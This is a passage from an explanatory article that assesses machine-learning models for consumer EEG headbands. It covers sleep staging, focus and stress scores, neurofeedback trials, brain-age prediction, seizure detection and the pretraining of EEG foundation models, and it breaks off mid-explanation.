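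The WPSG-I is a newer headband with six electrodes, two of them on the chin to record muscle activity. Its makers' algorithm reached a kappa of only 0.32 for N1, while people who scored the same recordings by eye reached 0.65. The recordings therefore contained much of the information needed to identify N1, but the algorithm did not use it. Better models could plausibly close some of that gap without new hardware.

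### Why human disagreement limits the scores

Technologists often disagree with each other. Markov and colleagues cite an average agreement of 82.6% between people scoring the same polysomnography. N1 is again the worst stage, because one technologist may mark the start of sleep a minute earlier than another.

Disagreement between technologists limits how well any model can score. Suppose each technologist gives the majority's label 91% of the time, independently of the others. Two technologists would then agree on about 83% of windows (0.91 × 0.91), which is close to the real figure. A model that always gave the majority's label would score only 91% against either technologist. To score higher, it would have to learn that person's individual habits. The 91% is a rough estimate, since technologists tend to depart from the majority on the same ambiguous windows, but the limit is clearly well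 below 100%.

A consensus of several experts evens out their individual scoring habits, which raises the highest agreement a model can reach. The Dreem 3S was scored against a consensus and the Muse S against one technologist, so the comparison favors the Dreem 3S. The difference between 0.80 and 0.76 is too small to show which headband is better.

Software that scores full polysomnography recordings isn't much more accurate than the headband models. Beacon also sells a program for clinical recordings, which reached 84% overall agreement in a test on 100 patients, according to Innolitics' *SleepStageML* (2024). Bitbrain's model reached about 86% with two forehead channels, although its participants were healthy adults, whose sleep is probably easier to score.

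### Is Muse "on par" with experts?

In June 2025, Muse announced, without giving figures, that its sleep-staging accuracy was "on par with expert sleep scorers" and that it was now "going beyond human capabilities".

The published evidence broadly supports the first claim for fairly young adults in a laboratory. If the mix of stages is the same as in the Dreem example, 82.6% agreement between human scorers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.76. The Muse S achieved a kappa of 0.76 in the Ottawa study, published six months after the announcement.

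It is still only indirect support, because one technologist scored each night and we can't tell how closely two would have agreed on those recordings. In the 2020 Dreem study, five experts scored the same nights and averaged 86.4%, and the headband was slightly below them at 83.5%. Interaxon could settle this by having several technologists score the same Muse nights and publishing the results for each stage.

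The Ottawa study may not have tested the system in the announcement. Interaxon was promoting its newer headband, the Muse S Athena, together with its foundation model, but Lanthier and colleagues tested a Muse S with software they identify only as "sleep staging v2".

Scoring sleep live is also harder than scoring it afterward. In the Ottawa study, the recordings went to Interaxon's servers in the morning, so the software could use data from both before and after each window. Muse's *Sleep, by Design* (2025) describes features that play sounds during deep sleep and wake the user at the lightest point of the final sleep cycle. These features have to identify the current stage without later data. Interaxon says it has tested real-time staging, but the accuracy figures it cites from the Ottawa study don't apply to that.

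This kind of test can't show that a model scores sleep better than a human, because it treats the technologist's labels as correct. Any window where the model improved on the technologist would count as a mistake. A company would need a different measure, such as whether its model's stages predict people's memory or health better than a technologist's do.

Interaxon also misleadingly advertises "88 to 96% agreement with polysomnography" on the Muse website. Those figures are the Ottawa study's accuracies for single stages, with N1 and N2 merged into "light sleep", and they are inflated by the same effect that made the Dreem 3S look 95% accurate on N1. A wrong label counts as an error for two stages, the true one and the one the headband assigned, so the overall error rate is half the sum of the four stage error rates (3.6%, 12.3%, 6.2% and 4.0%), or about 13%. Overall agreement was therefore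 about 87%, just below the advertised range, and it would be lower still with N1 scored separately.

### What unlabelled nights can add

Estevan and colleagues found that pretraining on unlabelled nights improved sleep staging much more when labelled nights were scarce. They pretrained the encoder on 239 nights that people over 60 had recorded at home without a technician, then trained the whole network on labelled laboratory nights. Pretraining raised accuracy from 72% to 80% when they used only 7.5% of the labelled nights (about nine), and from 86.4% to 87.2% when they used all of them.

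A model can learn from unlabelled overnight recordings how conditions in real bedrooms affect the signal, and how much sleep varies between people and from night to night. People still have to teach it where N1 ends and N2 begins, because that boundary is a convention. Unlabelled recordings also can't make up for an electrode that the headband lacks, or be used to check whether the model's labels are right.

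Scoring more nights with the same model won't correct its biases. If Muse's software adds 15 minutes of deep sleep to the average night, a study of a million nights will give a very precise average that is 15 minutes too high. A customer may still be able to compare one month with the next if the error stays the same, but it doesn't always. Lanthier and colleagues found that the Muse S underestimated how long people took to fall asleep, and that the error was larger for those who took longer, so an app would understate the difference between bad sleepers and good ones.

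The same problem could affect research on ageing. When Interaxon ran its model on the 1,020 home nights, the model scored less deep and REM sleep and more N2 in older people, which Muse says matches earlier research. The pattern is probably real, but the Dreem results suggest that the model might make different mistakes on older people. If so, some of the apparent change with age could come from the model. A few hundred properly labelled laboratory nights from older people and patients would test this better than another million unlabelled nights from the archive.

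## Models that estimate focus, calm and other mental states

Many headband apps also score the wearer's state of mind during the day. They use a model called a mental-state classifier, which turns a short stretch of EEG into a label such as "distracted" or a score such as 72 out of 100 for focus. Unlike sleep stages, these scores have no medical definition to check them against.

### How an app produces a score

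Emotiv's headsets give six scores: stress, engagement, interest, excitement, attention and relaxation. The company keeps its algorithms secret, but software of this kind usually starts by cutting the signal into windows of a few seconds and measuring the strength of each frequency band. Researchers at NASA turned three of the bands into an "engagement index" in the 1990s:

engagement = beta / (theta + alpha)

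Suppose theta and alpha each measure 10 units and beta measures 8. The index, beta divided by the sum of theta and alpha, is 8/20, or 0.4. If the person closes their eyes and alpha rises to 30, the index drops to 0.2, even if they closed their eyes to concentrate on a piece of music. Emotiv's *Performance metrics* similarly describes engagement as more beta and less alpha.

Newer systems use a neural network that learns features directly from the signal, as the sleep-scoring networks do. In either case, a classifier combines the features into a single score, such as a 70% probability that the person is distracted. The score fluctuates from one window to the next, so the app averages it over time. Averaging over a longer period makes the score steadier but slower to react. Emotiv tunes its excitement score to follow changes over several seconds.

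Emotiv's software learns each user's normal range and reports where they are within it, on a scale from 0 to 100. A stress score of 70 therefore means that stress is high for that person, and someone who is tense all day, every day, might get a middling score. An employer could not use these scores to tell which of two workers was more stressed. The EU's AI Act also bans most emotion recognition at work.

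### The labelling problem

Nobody can observe calm or stress directly, so developers have to label recordings indirectly. Emotiv designs experiments to put people into a chosen state and, where possible, checks the result by observing them, taking physiological measurements and asking them how they feel.

For its stress score, Emotiv had more than 30 volunteers play frustrating games, according to the company's *What are the detections based on?*. In a game similar to Pac-Man, the controls increasingly failed or reversed. In a shooting game, enemies gradually overwhelmed the player, whose equipment was unreliable. The volunteers wore sensors for heart activity, breathing, sweat and blood pressure, and described how they felt before and after playing. A psychologist accompanied them. Emotiv has not published the data.

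This is a reasonable way to get labels, but the body sensors mostly measure arousal, which also rises when people are enjoying themselves. Emotiv defines excitement as arousal "with a positive value". So the "stress" label depends heavily on the game's design and the players' reports. Frustrated players may also clench their jaws, and a model could do well in the experiment by detecting the clenching.

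Other datasets rely on self-report alone. *EEG2Rep* (Foumani, Irtza et al., 2024), a paper from Monash University and Emotiv, used two public ones recorded with Emotiv headsets. For DREAMER, 23 people watched clips and rated their emotions after each. One rating covers the whole clip, so every two-second window gets the same label, even in the dull parts. For STEW, 48 people rated their mental workload from 1 to 9, and any rating above 4 counted as high, so a 5 gets the same label as a 9 but a different one from a 4.

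The easiest labels to get come from the app's own instructions. A developer could label everything recorded after "focus on your breath" as focused, which would cover millions of meditation sessions without manual labeling. Many of those labels would be wrong, because people's minds wander while they meditate. Using the app's existing calm scores as labels would just train the new model to copy the old one. A big archive is less useful here than it is for sleep, because nobody can label meditation sessions afterwards.

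### Emotiv's driver-attention test

Emotiv's driver-attention model shows how companies develop and report such classifiers. An announcement on the company's website (Duran, 2024) describes recordings from 18 people who each spent 45 minutes in a driving simulator and were distracted at intervals by phone calls, text messages, navigation, music selection, conversation and mental arithmetic. Emotiv's first algorithm, from 2013, reached 68% accuracy. In 2015 Mahsa Salehi, a doctoral student sponsored by Emotiv, raised that to 72% by combining several models. EEG2Rep, the system in the 2024 paper of the same name, reached 80.07%.

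The paper itself reports 17 people, with about 40 minutes of data from each. By either count, the whole dataset is 11 to 14 hours long.

EEG2Rep first trains without labels, by hiding half of each two-second window and learning to predict a summary of the hidden part. It then learns from the labels. Without the first stage, the same network reached 72.95%. All three results come from the same drivers, so the improvement since 2013 did not come from additional labelled recordings. Duran does not explain whether the earlier algorithms were evaluated on the same test, so the three figures may not be strictly comparable.

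Foumani and colleagues tested the model on drivers whose recordings it had not trained on, which is an important strength of the test. But they also reported a less flattering measure, the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher "distracted" score to a randomly chosen distracted moment than to a randomly chosen attentive one. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. EEG2Rep scored 66.14%, so it would put about one pair in three in the wrong order.

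As with N1 sleep, accuracy probably looks high here because one label is much more common than the other. In one comparison, a rival method called TS-TCC reached 76% accuracy with an AUROC of just 56%. The 80% in Emotiv's announcement therefore makes the model look much better than it is.

It's also unclear what the model detects. Researchers labelled each moment by what the driver was doing, and several of the distractions involved talking. Talking moves the jaw, so the model may partly be detecting speech, which wouldn't help it identify a silent driver who is daydreaming.

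A test on 17 drivers can show that the recordings contain some information about distraction, but not how many customers the model would work for. Even if the model had worked for all 17, that would be statistically compatible with it failing for about one person in six. People also drive differently in a simulator, where a mistake does no harm, and these drivers wore a 14-channel headset.

False alarms would be another problem. If a driver is distracted 5% of the time, an hour contains 90 distracted two-second windows and 1,710 attentive ones. A detector that classified 80% of each kind correctly, which is better than EEG2Rep's AUROC suggests it would do, would catch 72 distracted windows but also raise 342 false alarms, so about five in six alarms would be wrong. Averaging over longer periods would reduce false alarms but delay warnings.

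### Why scores fall on new people

Foumani and colleagues tested EEG2Rep in the same way on three other tasks that used Emotiv headsets. The labelled training data included no recordings from the people in the tests.

| Task | People in dataset | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes open or closed | 13 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| High or low mental workload | 48 | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| Distracted or attentive driving | 17 | 80.1% | 66.1% |
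| High or low emotional arousal | 23 | 60.4% | 59.4% |

The model did very well at detecting whether people's eyes were open, which has a large and reliable effect on alpha waves. It did only slightly better than chance on emotional arousal.

Newer and larger models have not solved this. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten EEG foundation models on 58 tasks, mostly by leaving each model unchanged and training a simple classifier on its output. Most of the models beat chance on most tasks when tested on new people. The hardest tasks included telling high from low arousal in people watching videos and identifying which of two speakers a listener was paying attention to. On a task with three levels of workload, seven of the ten models performed close to chance, even though the researchers had trained the classifiers on other recordings from the same people. Retraining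 each entire model improved its performance relative to conventional networks, so these results understate what a developer could achieve with enough labelled data.

The equipment used in those three tasks had between 32 and 69 channels. When Lu and colleagues blanked out at least 60% of the channels, most models fell to near chance on most of the tasks tested. A four-channel headband has far fewer channels than that, although a model designed for four channels would probably perform better than one that had lost the rest. Techwalla's *Brain Fitness Tracker Claims vs. Evidence* cites a more encouraging review of 57 studies of mental fatigue, which found that dense electrode arrays had no advantage over standard ones. It also cites a 2025 review in which workload classifiers became significantly less accurate when people were multitasking, as office workers often are.

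Models score lower on new people partly because brains, skulls and electrode positions differ. Suppose one person's alpha measures 20 units when relaxed and 12 when concentrating, while another's measures 10 and 6. A cutoff of 15 works for the first person but labels the second as always concentrating. A model trained on recordings from both people can use a different cutoff for each. Scaling the score to the user, as Emotiv does, would also solve the problem in this example.

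Scaling can't help if the pattern differs between people. *Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation* (Treves, 2025) cites brain-scanner research in which activity predicted mind-wandering within each person, but the location of that activity differed between people. EEG patterns may well vary similarly.

Within-person tests can also be too easy. If a researcher shuffles the windows from one session and tests the model on a random tenth of them, most test windows will have been recorded close in time to training windows, with the same sweat and the same slightly loose electrode. The model can then succeed by recognising that part of the session. Testing on new people prevents this, but it also excludes what a consumer app could learn about its user over time. The fairest test for a headband would be to train the model on some of a customer's days and test it on later ones.

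### Muse's meditation feedback

Muse uses its mental-state scores for neurofeedback, which means playing back a signal from someone's brain in real time so that they can learn to change it. The wearer closes their eyes and concentrates on breathing. According to *Neurofeedback and meditation technology in outpatient offender treatment*, the default rainforest setting plays storms and hard rain when the app classifies the wearer's mind as wandering, wind and soft rain when neutral, and dripping water and birdsong when calm. Afterwards the app reports the percentage of time spent calm, the number of bird chirps and the number of "recoveries" from an active to a calmer state.

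Banville and colleagues describe Muse's algorithm as a trade secret that uses machine learning to reward a fall in EEG signs of mind-wandering. Treves thinks it probably rewards alpha and theta waves and filters out muscle and eye activity. Before each session, the app takes a short baseline reading for comparison. Early versions took this reading during a word-association task, and Muse 2 takes it during a brief meditation. The user has no say in this calibration and can't tell the app when they actually feel calm.

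Because the algorithm is secret, outside researchers have to judge it by its output. The offender-treatment study cites initial evidence that two of Muse's measures, average calm and recoveries, are valid indicators of mindfulness. *Measuring Meditation Progress with a Consumer-Grade EEG Device* (Acabchuk, Simon and colleagues, 2020) compared Muse's measures with mindfulness scores in 53 novice meditators.

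### Does neurofeedback help?

Muse advertises that users can see when their mind drifts and "train it back". The company writes in *What is Neurofeedback and Biofeedback?* that studies have shown neurofeedback can reduce anxiety symptoms by up to 60%.

Treves and co-workers reviewed studies of consumer devices used during mindfulness meditation. They found 16 randomised trials with 763 participants. Most of these trials compared a device with a meditation app, and 11 used Muse. They also found five smaller studies in which the same people meditated with and without feedback.

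People who used the devices reported slightly less psychological distress than the control groups. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.16 when the reviewers counted as zero any results that the trials had measured but not reported. At 0.16, the average device user would be less distressed than about 56% of the control group. An apparent improvement on cognitive tests shrank from 0.31 to 0.07 after the same correction and was no longer statistically significant. The reviewers found no reliable effect on mindfulness or physical health.

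They also found no good evidence that the devices teach people to control the brain signals they target. In the three trials that reported those signals, the device users did no better than the control groups. Calm scores may rise with practice, but they seem to rise about as much without the feedback.

None of the 21 studies used sham neurofeedback, in which the control group wears the same device but hears feedback from someone else's brain. Without this control, researchers can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of wearing an impressive device and expecting it to work. Treves considers this kind of placebo effect, called "neurosuggestion", the more plausible explanation for the small reduction in distress.

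Sham-controlled trials exist for other kinds of neurofeedback. In *Alpha activity neuromodulation induced by individual alpha-based neurofeedback learning in ecological context*, 48 healthy people trained with a wearable EEG device over 12 weeks. Alpha activity increased only in those who heard feedback from their own brains. But both they and the sham group became less anxious and more relaxed, with no significant difference between the groups. Techwalla reports that the science consultant Robert Thibault searched more than 3,000 publications and found only 11 double-blind, sham-controlled studies. In ten of them, people given false feedback improved as much as people given real feedback.

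Defenders of neurofeedback argue that many sham-controlled trials were badly designed. *The Fallacy of Sham-Controlled Neurofeedback Trials* (2018) examined six of them and found no evidence that participants had learned to change their EEG. It attributes this to training methods that went against well-established principles of learning. If participants did not learn to change their EEG, the trials did not test the effects of successful neurofeedback training.

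People in the alpha trial learned to change their brain activity but gained no measurable extra benefit, so that objection, though fair, doesn't apply there. It also doesn't apply to *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children*, in which 80% of the children learned to change the targeted signal, but their core ADHD symptoms improved no more than those of the children who received sham training.

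The alpha trial could easily have missed a small benefit, because it had only about 24 people in each group. Researchers would need roughly 600 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. That would be a very large study for a university, but Interaxon already runs studies with its customers and could recruit that many through its app. With participants' consent, it could give half of them real feedback and the other half recordings of someone else's feedback.

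### The case for tracking one person

Even accurate scores would not guarantee that neurofeedback improves people's lives. The makers' better argument is that a score can be useful to one person over time. Neurable points out that people can look up a year of their own sleep, heart rate and exercise, but "there is no year of brain data to pull up". Someone could use such a record to see whether they concentrate better in the morning, or after giving up coffee. Their score of 70 could mean something different from a colleague's, as long as its meaning for them stayed the same.

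Training a model on the individual user avoids much of the difficulty models have with new people, and some of the critics' evidence supports this approach. Treves suggests that devices might work better if users could indicate when they felt calm or focused, so that the software could learn each person's patterns. Emotiv already trains its mental-command software on the individual user. Users would still be reporting their own states, but each model's labels would all come from one person.

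A consistent trend in a focus score could still be caused by something other than focus. If someone always wears the headband at a desk in the morning and on a sofa in the evening, differences in posture and jaw tension could look like differences in focus. A company could check for this by asking users at random moments what they were doing and how focused they felt, then testing whether the score predicted their answers on later days.

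Automatic scaling also makes long-term changes harder to track. If the software keeps updating a person's normal range, any lasting change will gradually become part of that range. Someone who became calmer over a year could find their average score back at 50. Emotiv's exported files also include the unscaled values, which might preserve the change, but a customer who looks only at the 0-to-100 display would miss it.

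## Models that predict age and disease

Headband makers usually know their customers' ages, which people enter when they set up the app, but rarely know who is ill. Researchers can try to get around this by training a model to predict age from EEG and then checking whether people whose EEG looks old for their age are less healthy. Banville and colleagues built such an age model from Muse recordings, and it has the most complete public documentation of any model built from a headband maker's archive. The team included scientists from Interaxon and the drug company Roche, and customers had accepted a privacy policy that covered scientific research.

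### From brain rhythms to an age

The study used 4,191 meditation recordings and 1,020 overnight sleep recordings, with one recording per person in each set. The researchers split every recording into nine frequency bands, from 0.1–1 Hz up to 35–49 Hz. In each band, they measured the signal strength at each of the four electrodes and how closely the signals at each of the six pairs of electrodes rose and fell together. These ten numbers form a covariance matrix for each band, which gives 90 numbers per meditation. For each night, the researchers calculated separate matrices for wake and each of the four sleep stages, which gives 450 numbers.

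The fullest version of the model also compared signals across bands, such as slow waves at the left of the forehead with faster waves behind the right ear. It treated each electrode's recording in each band as a separate signal, which gives 36 signals and 666 numbers per meditation, or 3,330 per night. This version predicted age best, even with only four electrodes.

A method called ridge regression turned the numbers into an age by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results:

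predicted age = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The x's come from the EEG, and training sets the weights (the w's) and the starting value b. An ordinary regression would choose whichever weights gave the smallest errors on the training recordings. With 3,330 weights and only about 918 people to learn from, it could match every age in the training set exactly and still fail on anyone new. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights, so training minimises:

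(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The researchers chose the strength of the penalty, λ, using only the training recordings. They ran the whole procedure 100 times, each time holding back a random tenth of the people for testing.

| Recordings | Median R-squared | Average error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Meditation | 0.34 | 9.27 |
| Whole night, all stages | 0.47 | 7.57 |
| N2 only | 0.37 | 8.63 |
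| N3 only | 0.37 | 8.46 |
| REM only | 0.22 | 9.63 |
| Wake only | 0.20 | 9.61 |

R-squared is the share of the variation in age that the model accounts for. It would be 0 for a model that gave everyone the average age and 1 for a perfect model. Guessing the median age for everyone gave an average error of 12.14 years for the meditation recordings and 11.42 years for the overnight sleep recordings. The model cut that error by about a quarter for meditation and a third for sleep. The two samples differed in size and age mix, and the sleep recordings were far longer, so these results don't prove that sleep recordings are better for predicting age.

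The model seems to have used real signs of ageing. In sleep recordings, the most useful feature was activity at 12–15 Hz during N2, where sleep spindles appear, and the second most useful was the slow delta waves of N3. Older people have fewer spindles and weaker slow waves. In meditation recordings, the model relied mostly on the alpha range, 8–12 Hz, and the alpha rhythm's peak frequency falls with age.

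Age models built on laboratory EEG aren't much more accurate. Banville and colleagues cite R-squared values of 0.33 to 0.61 from a benchmark of such models, and an average error of 7.8 years from a large sleep study. The comparison is loose because samples with a wider range of ages produce larger errors, and because the Muse recordings all had excellent signal quality. But it suggests that four dry electrodes capture much of what EEG can reveal about age.

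### The brain age gap

Researchers call the model's estimate of a person's age their "brain age", and subtract the person's real age to get the brain age gap. If the model predicts 52 for a 44-year-old, the gap is +8 years. Researchers hope that a large positive gap is a sign of disease or early brain ageing.

For one person, a gap of +8 years means very little, because it is barely more than the model's average error. The gaps in the sleep sample had a standard deviation of 9.9 years, so if they followed a bell curve, about one person in five had a gap of +8 years or more. Most of those people were presumably healthy.

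The gap also depends on age. A regression that explains only part of the variation pulls its predictions toward the middle of the sample, which was about 44 for the nights. With an R-squared of 0.47, it would typically predict about 35 for a 25-year-old and 56 for a 70-year-old. An ordinary 70-year-old would therefore have a gap of −14 and appear 14 years younger. A company would have to correct for this before showing customers a brain age. Even after the correction, on the same assumptions, about one in eight 44-year-olds would have a gap of +8 or more.

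A more accurate age model wouldn't necessarily detect disease better, because a model that predicted everyone's age perfectly would show no gap between predicted and actual age for anyone, sick or well. The gap is useful only if health causes some of the errors. The Muse study had no medical records or cognitive tests, so it couldn't establish how many of the errors were due to health. Some people in the training set may also have been ill, which could make the gap less sensitive to disease.

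### Eight people over many months

Banville and colleagues also ran the model on repeated recordings from eight people, over periods of 153 to 529 days. Four people contributed 497 meditations and the other four 539 nights. Each person's estimates varied between recordings, with a standard deviation of 3.3 to 6.0 years, but their averages stayed fairly level over the months.

For sleep, the standard deviation averaged 4.4 years within one person and was 9.9 years between people. Squaring the two figures suggests that roughly a fifth of the variation (19 out of 98) is temporary. Poor sleep may explain part of this, since sleep deprivation alters slow waves and spindles, which the model relies on. Tiredness also changes the alpha rhythm during meditation. A five-year rise in brain age overnight may therefore only reflect tiredness.

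The remaining variation is stable, but it may not reflect health. Someone's head shape or the way the band fits could shift all their age estimates in the same direction. Entering the wrong birth year would also produce a stable gap between predicted and recorded age. The sleep results may look slightly steadier than they should because three of the four people had also supplied a night to the training set. 529 days is too short to show whether the method could detect a slow decline.

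Repeated recording is still the best argument for using a headband here. Banville and colleagues cite another study in which the night-to-night standard deviation fell from 7.5 years to 3 when researchers averaged four nights. Many headband owners record four nights in a week, but few people would spend that long in a laboratory.

### What laboratory nights reveal about disease

Most of the evidence connecting sleep EEG with disease comes from sleep laboratories. *Sleep-Based Brain Age Is Reduced in Advanced Inner Engineering Meditators* (Banks, Hariri and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on about 15,000 people that related the brain age gap to ten-year risks of outcomes including dementia, stroke, depression and death. The 2025 study applied a similar model to Dreem headband recordings and compared the results with those from overnight laboratory recordings at Massachusetts General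 Hospital.

| Group | People | Recorded with | Average gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 153 | Laboratory | +10.5 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 205 | Laboratory | +8.8 |
| Cognitive symptoms, no diagnosis | 697 | Laboratory | +2.0 |
| No dementia or cognitive symptoms | 7,618 | Laboratory | +2.4 |
| Healthy patients | 112 | Laboratory | +0.6 |
| Healthy Dreem users | 1,077 | Headband | −0.2 |
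| Experienced meditators | 34 | Headband | −5.9 |

The average gaps for dementia and mild cognitive impairment are high, but they are uncertain by about five years either way, and neither difference from the no-dementia group met the study's strict threshold for significance. The result for people with symptoms but no diagnosis is more discouraging, because an early-warning test would most need to identify them, and their average gap was no higher than that of people without symptoms.

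Even a large difference between group averages can be a poor basis for a test. The published margin of error implies that gaps in the no-dementia group had a standard deviation of about 8 years. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 older people, of whom 50 have dementia, and flags everyone with a gap above 10.5 years. It would flag about 25 of the 50 people with dementia and about 150 people without it, so about six out of seven flags would be wrong.

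Every patient with dementia or mild cognitive impairment in the comparison slept in the laboratory. Only the meditators and people who reported being healthy wore the Dreem headband. To make the recordings comparable, Banks and colleagues filtered the Dreem signal so that its average frequency spectrum matched that of the laboratory recordings. This was sensible, but it makes the near-zero gap for healthy Dreem users only weak evidence that the headband and the laboratory agree.

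The result for meditators is hard to interpret. They had trained for years, followed a vegan diet before the retreat and were unusually well educated, but the study had no data on the Dreem users' education or diet. The meditators also slept an hour and a half less than the Dreem users. The meditators' gap did not change significantly after the retreat and was not significantly related to how many years they had practised.

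Medication also complicates prediction, especially for depression. Benzodiazepines alter sleep EEG, and many antidepressants reduce REM sleep. A model trained to separate depressed customers from healthy ones might learn to recognise the effects of medication, which would make it useless for finding people who haven't yet seen a doctor. Dreem's healthy group excluded people with depression, so the study provides no evidence on whether a headband could detect it.

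### Piramidal's seizure detector

Seizures are much easier to label than early dementia, because an expert can mark when one starts and stops. That makes them a natural target for Piramidal, the start-up working with Cleveland Clinic. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026), the company trained its model on public EEG datasets and then fine-tuned it on the hospital's own recordings. Three senior EEG readers and three physicians had labelled thousands of hours of those recordings, agreeing on when and where in the brain each seizure began. None of the data described came from consumer headbands.

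In a pilot on past recordings, the model found nine in ten seizures, and nine in ten of its alarms were real. Press reports of the 90% figure left out the information about false alarms. Cleveland Clinic calls the second result "90% specificity", but specificity normally means the share of seizure-free stretches that a detector correctly does not flag. Statisticians call the share of alarms that are real "precision", which depends heavily on how common seizures are.

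If the pilot had contained 100 seizures in 1,000 hours, the detector would have caught 90 and raised 10 false alarms, or one every 100 hours. The same detector would raise about 80 false alarms in one night if 1,000 headband owners without epilepsy each slept for eight hours with it running. In the hospital, a technologist would check each alarm on a central screen, but a customer at home would have to decide alone whether to worry.

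The amount of data Piramidal used for training is uncertain. 許 gives more than four million hours, while the American Hospital Association's *4 Takeaways on Cleveland Clinic’s New AI Co-Pilot for Brain ICU Care* gives nearly a million, from public datasets, the clinic and other partners. The collection may have grown between the two reports. The lower figure implies about 20 million channel-hours, well below Interaxon's archive, and the higher one implies about 80 million. Cleveland Clinic's account of the pilot gives no total.

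*BioSerenity-E1* (2025) reports a similar result for another medical model, which caught 91% of seizures, with an AUROC of 93%. Good results on one group of patients may not carry over to another, though. EEG varies considerably between people, and traditional deep learning models often fail to generalise across patients (Kwon, Shin and Kim, *Cross-Subject Seizure Detection in EEG using Foundation Model*, 2025). Piramidal's pilot used recordings from the same hospital that had supplied its fine-tuning data, so its model might do worse elsewhere.

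As of September 2026, the hospital had not started using the system with patients. In Cleveland Clinic's *Integrating AI Into EEG Evaluation and Epilepsy Care (Podcast)* (2026), Imad Najm, who directs its epilepsy centre, said he hoped for FDA approval in the last quarter of the year. He also said the model labels abnormal patterns but is not trained to interpret them in light of a patient's condition.

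### What four dry electrodes might detect

Slow waves and spindles involve large areas of cortex and show up clearly at the forehead, which is probably why the Muse age model did so well. A disease that changes them could plausibly be detectable in a headband recording too. Many seizures start in one small region, and a Muse could miss one that began far from its four sensors and didn't spread. Locating where a seizure began, which the Piramidal model is meant to do, would also be difficult with a Muse.

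Having few sensors does not by itself rule out medical use. Dina (2026), in *Only 27% of US hospitals can run an EEG. Epitel raised $26m*, describes a wireless, four-sensor medical device for seizures that patients can wear for up to 30 days. Its FDA label classes it as a monitor, not a diagnostic tool. Muse has no such medical role. Interaxon describes it as a general wellness product that is not intended to diagnose any disease.

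Sleep-based disease models calculate their features separately for each sleep stage, so staging errors on headbands would also distort those features. Dreem's software made such errors often in older adults. If software labels N2 windows as N3 (deep sleep), for example, it lowers the average slow-wave activity measured in N3, which could make the sleeper appear older than they are.

Beacon Biosignals, Dreem's owner, plans to get the missing medical labels through a company it bought, which tests more than 100,000 Americans a year for sleep apnoea at home. Beacon's Jake Donoghue told MIT News that if one of those patients developed Parkinson's years later, the old recording would become "a window into the disease before symptoms emerged". Researchers could compare such recordings with those of patients of the same age who stayed healthy.

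Interaxon could try the same approach. It had more than 500,000 users in 2021, so a disease that eventually affected one in a hundred of them would produce 5,000 cases, over thirty times the number of dementia patients in the Boston comparison. But to identify those cases, Interaxon would have to ask customers for their diagnoses years after they bought a headband, including those who had stopped wearing it.

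## How EEG foundation models are trained

Developers first pretrain an encoder on recordings without labels, then adapt it to particular tasks. The published models follow broadly the same steps but use different pretraining tasks. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 of these models, two-thirds of which appeared in 2025 or 2026. Most were trained on hospital and laboratory recordings, and some of the steps work quite differently on a headband's four channels.

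### From signal to tokens

Software first resamples the EEG signal, often to 200 samples a second, and cuts each channel into one-second pieces called patches. At that rate, ten seconds of EEG from a four-channel headband gives 40 patches of 200 numbers each. The network's first layer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the later layers can use. The standard version of the REVE model (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) uses tokens of 512 numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the patch's voltages, and training sets the weights.

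A token made this way doesn't include its patch's time or position on the head, so the model has to add them. *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data* (Jiang, Zhao and Lu, 2024) introduced LaBraM, which learns a list of numbers for each named electrode position in the standard clinical system and another for each second of the window, then adds the two matching lists to each token. REVE calculates its lists from the electrode's three coordinates on the head and the time of the patch, using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. This lets REVE handle any point on the scalp, including electrodes that LaBraM can't place because their names aren't in its table.

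The tokens then enter a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with information from all the others, in proportions that the network calculates from the tokens themselves. A token that holds the first half of a K-complex, one of the signs of N2 sleep, can then draw on the token that holds the rest. Each layer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the recording quadruples the number of comparisons.

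### Hiding patches and predicting them

The most common training method is to hide parts of the recording and have the model fill them in. *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (Portmann and Morishima, 2026) covers 19 models, of which 12 predict the hidden signal values and five predict codes that represent the hidden parts.

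REVE hides 55% of the patches. In the ten-second example, that leaves 18 visible and 22 hidden. The encoder processes only the visible ones. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output along with a blank placeholder for each hidden patch, marked with its position and time, and predicts the missing voltages. Training adjusts both networks to reduce this loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are:

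L = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ |x̂ᵢₜ − xᵢₜ|

N is the number of hidden patches, i runs over those patches, and t runs over the samples within each one. The recorded voltage is xᵢₜ and the model's prediction is x̂ᵢₜ. The vertical bars mean the difference between them, ignoring its sign, and each Σ means a sum.

Many models in other fields square the differences instead. With squaring, a 100-microvolt error on a movement spike would count as much as a hundred 10-microvolt errors, and much of the training would go toward fitting spikes. Without squaring, the same error counts as much as ten. El Ouahidi and colleagues chose the unsquared version because EEG is so noisy.

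Developers also hide patches in blocks that span several seconds and electrodes within 3 centimetres of each other. If they hid patches at random, the model could often fill one in by copying the signal from a neighbouring electrode, and would learn little. After pretraining, they discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

### LaBraM's codes

Jiang and colleagues first tried to train a network to reconstruct raw EEG, but the loss did not converge, so they trained LaBraM to predict a simplified description of each hidden patch instead.

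Training takes two stages. In the first, a network called a tokenizer converts each one-second patch of the recording into 64 numbers and replaces them with the closest of 8,192 entries in a codebook. A decoder then learns to reproduce the patch's frequency spectrum from that entry alone. The spectrum gives each frequency's strength and its phase, meaning where the wave is in its cycle. Training adjusts the codebook until patches with similar spectra tend to share an entry.

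In the second stage, LaBraM sees a recording with half its patches hidden and has to choose the right code for each:

L = −Σᵢ ln p(vᵢ)

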